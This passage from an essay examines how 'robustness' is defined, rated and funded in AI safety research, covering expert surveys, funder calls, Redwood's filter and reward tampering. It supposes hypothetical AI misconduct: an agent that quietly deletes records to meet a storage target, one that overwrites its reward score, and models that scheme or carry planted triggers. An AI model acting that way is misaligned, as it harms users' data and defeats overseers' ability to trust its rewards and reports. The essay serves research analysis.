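They defined robustness as reducing vulnerability to hazards "from sources other than the model itself", which rules out strategic misbehaviour. But one reason they gave for the high importance rating was that adversarial robustness is necessary for worst-case reliability, which covers strategic misbehaviour. They also argued that it would make AI judges harder to exploit and would help build a safety community. They did not consider every reason decisive on its own, so a reader who rejects one could still accept the rating.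 The three dots do not show how much weight each reason carried.

### What 53 experts rated

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided the field much more finely. They invited 515 researchers to rate up to 105 areas from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability, and 53 responded. An area was important if solving it would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or costing more than $10 billion. It was tractable if spending $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The team ranked the 76 areas with enough answers by multiplying their average ratings for importance and tractability.

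Their "Robustness" category had five areas:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 15 |
| Uncertainty quantification | 3.75 | 3.75 | 35 |
| Defending against poisoning and backdoors | 3.75 | 3.75 | 36 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 | 3.25 | 51 |
| Adversarial robustness to perturbations | 3.25 | 3.00 | 65 |

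A single score for "robustness" would have hidden a spread of 50 places in the ranking. Experts rated defences against perturbations, the subject of most of the older image research, lowest of the five areas. They rated control mechanisms, which limit the damage an untrusted model can do, highest. But only four people rated each area. If one of them had rated the tractability of jailbreak defences one point higher, that area would have moved from 51st to 44th.

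None of the 105 areas was named for natural distribution shift. Robustness of vision systems was on the list, but too few people rated it. "Robustness to underspecification", which ranked 26th, used the word in yet another sense, to mean keeping agents aligned when their instructions are vague. Adversarial training for alignment was listed under training methods and ranked 42nd. Finding out what experts thought of robustness would therefore mean consulting at least three categories, and these would still reveal almost nothing about shift.

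### What funders said they were paying for

Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, began supporting this research early. In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky reported several grants for adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". Open Philanthropy's public descriptions of individual grants repeat that phrase and rarely add to it. For example, it gave no other explanation for recommending $1.43 million for Aleksander Mądry's work at MIT.

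Two of the descriptions combine different meanings of robustness. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California* lists $320,000, awarded in August 2021, for research on both adversarial robustness and generalisation to unfamiliar data, and gives one safety rationale for both. With a $2,351 contract, Open Philanthropy hoped to speed up progress in "adversarial, worst-case robustness". A specialist in image attacks would take that phrase to mean one subject, but someone worried about an AI agent waiting for a chance to misbehave could easily take it to mean two.

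By 2025 the funder was much more specific. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* gives the general reason for funding adversarial work, which is that repeated attack and defence are necessary for a low probability of catastrophic failure. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide for applicants, then makes two distinctions:

- It asks for *competent* violations, in which a model pursues a forbidden goal across several steps or situations. Mistakes, misunderstandings and hallucinations do not count.
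- It prefers *safety*, meaning violations that occur when nobody is trying to cause them, to *security*, meaning violations that an attacker causes.

The first is close to Christiano's distinction between benign and malign failures. Under these rules, an invoice that merely confuses the file agent would not qualify. An agent that quietly deleted records to meet a storage target, with no attacker involved, would be a nearly ideal example.

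### Three uses for the same research

Buck Shlegeris, who worked on Redwood's injury project, later listed three ways that research on adversarial robustness could reduce risk:

1. It could make AI reviewers harder for the models they check to fool.
2. It could make models harder for people to attack.
3. It could make models themselves less likely to take catastrophic actions on purpose.

Shlegeris was unsure whether the third use would work on a model that was already scheming, though he wrote that he had mostly been thinking of it during the injury project. Most ratings would put all three uses under "adversarial robustness", even though a method could succeed at one and do nothing for the others. For example, a filter that blocks every jailbreak makes it harder for people to attack the model but doesn't change the model's goals.

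### Will companies supply robustness anyway?

The argument that suppliers will fix robustness failures holds for failures that customers notice. Suppose a customer sends the file agent 10,000 requests a year, and a software change makes it mishandle 9% of them. The customer will complain about those 900 errors within days, which gives the supplier a strong reason to fix the problem.

If the agent wipes the archive on one request in five million, the same customer can expect to lose its archive once in 500 years. A supplier with 1,000 such customers would lose about two archives a year and might find it cheaper to pay compensation than to look for the cause. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly accept that incentives make systems "partly robust", but not that incentives prepare them for extreme events outside past experience. They point to Boeing, which took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep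 up with a competitor. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

A company's incentive to defend against an attack depends on who gets hurt. A planted invoice that makes a model leak payroll data harms a paying customer, while a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon harms strangers. Companies' efforts against misuse have been correspondingly uneven, with far better safeguards on biology than on many other harmful subjects.

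A defender can reply, with some force, that a catastrophe would ruin the company that caused it, so the incentive extends to rare failures too. Shah's fairly low estimate of the risk relied mainly on such incentives. But a company can't lose more than it owns, however much damage it does, and it will spend little to prevent a failure it does not believe will happen. With a strategic model, the company would receive no complaints to respond to before the failure that matters. Critch himself applied the argument only to changing environments, where it works best.

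### Does a decade of failed defences make worst-case safety hopeless?

Pessimists fairly point out that tiny changes to a photograph are about the weakest attack anyone studies, and researchers do not yet know how to make models withstand even those. Woodside and Hendrycks wrote that no model had human-level robustness even on handwritten digits, one of the simplest image datasets. If the goal is a model that gives the right answer on every possible input, these failures are strong evidence that it is out of reach for now.

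An image classifier must always give a label and fails if it gives any of hundreds of wrong ones, whereas a file agent judged on worst-case reliability may refuse and fails only if it does something catastrophic. Suppose the agent has 40 tools and only two of them can destroy data. An attacker who can make it misuse the other 38 at will has shown that it is badly confused, but has not yet shown that the data is in danger. An agent can pass by refusing everything, so the uncertainty is about how much usefulness developers must give up for a given level of safety. Failures on photographs provide little evidence about that tradeoff.

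Open Philanthropy similarly suggests that ruling out competent violations may be easier than ruling out every kind of mistake. It would like someone to try building a model that never helps anyone make a bomb, which is a much narrower goal than building a model that nobody can fool.

A researcher who helped write the 2022 ratings later came to believe that progress would be much easier for language models than for image classifiers. But adapted attacks have since beaten most published defences for language models, so the pessimists were right about how hard the problem is, even though they were wrong to infer it from image classifiers. Their best remaining argument is Carlini's point that nobody has a formal definition of a dangerous answer, because a narrower set of failures is easier to prevent only if developers can specify it.

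Neither side's evidence applies to a model that misbehaves deliberately. Researchers have failed for ten years to stop networks from mistaking one object for another, but neither that failure nor a success would show whether developers can give a model good aims.

### Does all robustness research count towards alignment?

Woodside and Hendrycks have a sound argument for part of this claim. If real inputs include ones that attackers craft, then by definition a system with worst-case reliability must never produce a catastrophe on a crafted input. But their argument does not show that the system must also avoid harmless errors on such inputs, or that a model must avoid them to have good aims.

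Alignment researchers have debated that second point at length online. One supported the claim by citing a problem Christiano had described, in which a search for the highest-scoring plan exploits errors in the score. The agent's planner then has the same effect as an attacker, even though nobody is attacking, so the score needs adversarial robustness.

Others replied that the planner is not a separate agent. An agent that knows its values may contain errors has reason to avoid plans that look good only because of those errors, much as people do. One commenter imagined a genie handing over a 30,000-word book written to convince readers, as strongly as possible, that it contained the solution to alignment. A sensible reader would not trust the book and might not open it. The same commenter pointed out that people can break ChatGPT with strange prompts, but ChatGPT does not look for such prompts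 to break itself.

The claim is therefore strongest for systems that search hard against a learned score, and weaker for systems that mostly imitate people. Even where it holds, the score is the part that must be robust to strong search. Teaching a model to read a new date format is useful but does not help the score withstand such search.

The personal essay *The Hammer and the Nuke* tries to say exactly which robustness methods carry over. It considers an agent that can tamper with its own reward. Let π be the agent's policy, or way of choosing actions, R the reward for doing the task properly, and ν any change to the recorded reward. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Research on sabotaged rewards and the problem of tampering then look like this:

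$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t(R_t+\nu_t)\Big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_\pi\ \max_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t(R_t+\nu_t)\Big]$$

On the left, an enemy chooses the change that hurts the agent most. On the right, the agent causes the change that helps it most, and its actions determine which changes are possible.

Suppose the file agent earns 10 points for a night of sorting, and a saboteur can deduct up to 4. Training against the saboteur produces an agent that earns at least 6 whatever the saboteur does. If the agent could also open the score file and write 100, that training would not discourage it from doing so. The essay concludes that ordinary adversarial training does not carry over to alignment.

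The essay argues that *invariance* does carry over. An invariant agent behaves the same way whatever state the reward hardware is in, so it supposedly gains nothing by tampering with it. The essay therefore includes methods that can prove a model's output will not change, such as limiting how quickly the output can vary with the input, and excludes methods that only train against known attacks.

This last step does not work as stated, because an agent can tamper with its reward channel without reacting to what the channel contains. For example, an agent that overwrites its score with 100 every night, without ever reading the old score, is perfectly invariant to the file's contents but is still tampering with it. Existing proofs also usually cover only small changes around a given input, not every state of a piece of hardware.

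The essay admits other gaps. Somebody has to specify which parts of the world make up the reward channel, an agent might rewrite itself instead of its reward, and an untampered reward may still be the wrong one. These gaps don't undermine its more modest point that "robustness is necessary" is not a reason to fund a particular method until someone shows how that method provides the kind of robustness that is needed.

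### Did Redwood show that adversarial training cannot help?

Redwood's injury filter remained easy to fool, and some readers judged the method by this result. The conclusion they could justifiably draw depends on which of Shlegeris's three uses they had in mind.

It is reasonable evidence about how a model handles human attackers, because people carried out the attacks. Aidan O'Gara cited it as one sign that there would be no easy defence against misuse. Even for misuse, it shows only what a few rounds of training did for one small model. Later classifiers against misuse, trained on far more varied examples, withstood many more attempts.

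The result shows almost nothing about the use Shlegeris mainly had in mind, because the filter failed by misreading sentences and had no hidden goal to remove.

Experiments with planted triggers are better evidence for the critic, because the model was capable of behaving well but behaved badly when the trigger appeared. Open Philanthropy's guide still treats the results as unsettled and invites applicants to check whether adversarial training makes triggers worse, and how much the effect depends on details of the experiment.

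The funder itself thinks that adversarial training for language models generalises poorly and damages general ability. It also expects that searching for every kind of input that causes trouble may eventually become infeasible, so it prefers methods that need no such search, such as latent adversarial training. It lists deliberative alignment as promising too.

It also calls for methods that improve a single model without relying on a second model to catch its mistakes. Redwood's filter would not have met that requirement, because Redwood adversarially trained only the filter. Even a perfect filter would have left the generator as likely as before to write about injuries.

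### Will more capable models fix themselves?

Open Philanthropy excludes incompetent failures from its call for proposals because it expects them to fade as developers make models more capable. Woodside and Hendrycks, however, write that adversarial robustness "is barely helped by upstream capabilities", meaning general improvements in AI. Both can be right because Open Philanthropy was mainly referring to incompetent failures, while Woodside and Hendrycks were referring to attacks by an adversary who keeps searching until something works.

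The optimistic view has good support for natural changes in the data. Image classifiers that did better on ordinary photographs also did fairly predictably better on new ones. Better performance did not by itself close the gap between the two scores, but a customer who cares about the number of errors still benefits.

Attackers improve too, which weakens the case that more capable models will resist crafted inputs. *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment* rejects the hope that such models "won't be fooled like this". It argues that different models probably learn from similar material and share the same weaknesses, because few text datasets are as large as the internet. An attack developed on one model may then work on its successors. It adds that people have found jailbreaks that no automated search had found, so a test that finds no failures may only show that the testers lacked imagination.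 So far, targeted work on safeguards has explained more of the difference in how well models resist jailbreaks than general ability, which has explained little.

Greater ability could make strategic misbehaviour worse. A model has to understand its situation to recognise a test, and newer models generally understand theirs better. Woodside and Hendrycks similarly did not expect honesty to improve by default, because a more capable model has more to gain from lying well.

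Defenders of the optimistic view can say that capable models are easier to teach, because they can follow a rule's implications and might learn to apply it in cases their developers never imagined. Models that can't follow those implications will break the rule by accident. This argument is plausible, and it is part of the appeal of training models to reason about rules, but developers would still have to do the teaching, so the models would not be fixing themselves.

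### Who was confused?

The researcher who started the online debate about planners asked why safety properties should have to withstand an adversary at all, and was still confused about where the adversary would come from. One reply blamed the word "adversarial", which suggests somebody who wants the system to fail, although often the only requirement is that a measure of success should keep tracking real success when a system pursues that measure hard. Redwood regretted the overly positive tone of its first announcement.

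Shlegeris's list led to another misunderstanding. Someone who co-wrote the 2022 ratings commented that they had made the same point about monitoring years before. Shlegeris answered that the old sentences made a different argument, which he thought was wrong. A third person objected that he had skipped the word "separately" in the original. All three knew the subject well but could not agree on which use of robustness a single sentence was about.

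The other cases are inferences from what people wrote. Critch and the commenter seem to have given the same field different goals, though neither said so. Woodside and Hendrycks defined robustness more narrowly than one of their reasons for it required. Open Philanthropy's early grant descriptions are too short to show whether the thinking behind them was muddled or careful. A grant that covers both attacks and unfamiliar data is also a sensible way to support a young researcher who studies both.

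There is little evidence that this confusion affected funding. Open Philanthropy did become more specific between 2020 and 2025, but language models had changed the field by then, and it never said that it was correcting a confusion. It also kept supporting its earlier grantees. Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz* lists a further $114,000 for adversarial robustness in January 2023, and Open Philanthropy later recommended $343,235 for more work on adversarial examples at Carnegie Mellon. Coefficient Giving cautions that the areas in its 2025 call reflect what its evaluators know well and are not an objective ranking of importance.

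There is even less evidence about the effect on careers. Critch wrote partly for students and researchers who were thinking of changing fields, so a score of 1 out of 10 may have put some of them off. Anyone who read the score as a judgement on jailbreaks or hidden goals would have been misled. But nobody appears to have counted such readers, and Critch defined the area clearly enough that a careful reader would not have made the mistake.

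### The case for one broad label

A vague word can help recruit researchers. Woodside and Hendrycks explain that the 2021 paper was for academics, many of whom would not have welcomed a full discussion of existential risk. These academics already respected robustness as a subject. Woodside and Hendrycks say that working on it can also help build a safety community and improve the field's culture. They see a similar opportunity in research on planted triggers, which few people associated with safety at the time and which could give safety researchers useful credentials.

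O'Gara's version of this argument does not depend on vagueness. He expected perhaps 10,000 people to be working on AI safety within the decade, more than a handful of favoured topics could absorb. He did not claim that robustness was the best choice for any particular person, and he thought it should make up at most 5% or 10% of safety researchers' work at the time. But he wanted it to count as part of the field, and he hoped a few safety-minded papers would steer a much larger group towards more useful problems.

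Some tools are also useful for more than one kind of robustness. Latent adversarial training, for example, has helped against both jailbreaks and planted triggers, and a team that kept the subjects strictly apart might not have tried it on both. Hendrycks and colleagues' hope of unifying attacks and rare events was a reasonable research proposal, though later evidence from image models has mostly gone against it.

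Critch considered a similar trade-off for the term "AI safety", which can cover anything from self-driving cars to human extinction. He accepted that a broad term might help people form coalitions, but he thought it would not last as a name for the narrower problem, and that people who cared about one problem would resent having it treated as another. He compared the problems to knives and forks, which are both important for dining but not interchangeable.

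A funder can keep the broad heading if it specifies what it wants under that heading. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call groups jailbreaks, planted triggers and alternatives to adversarial training under "adversarial machine learning", a term that specialists in image attacks would recognise. The guide then states which failures the funder wants to prevent, and that a model's honest mistakes are not among them.
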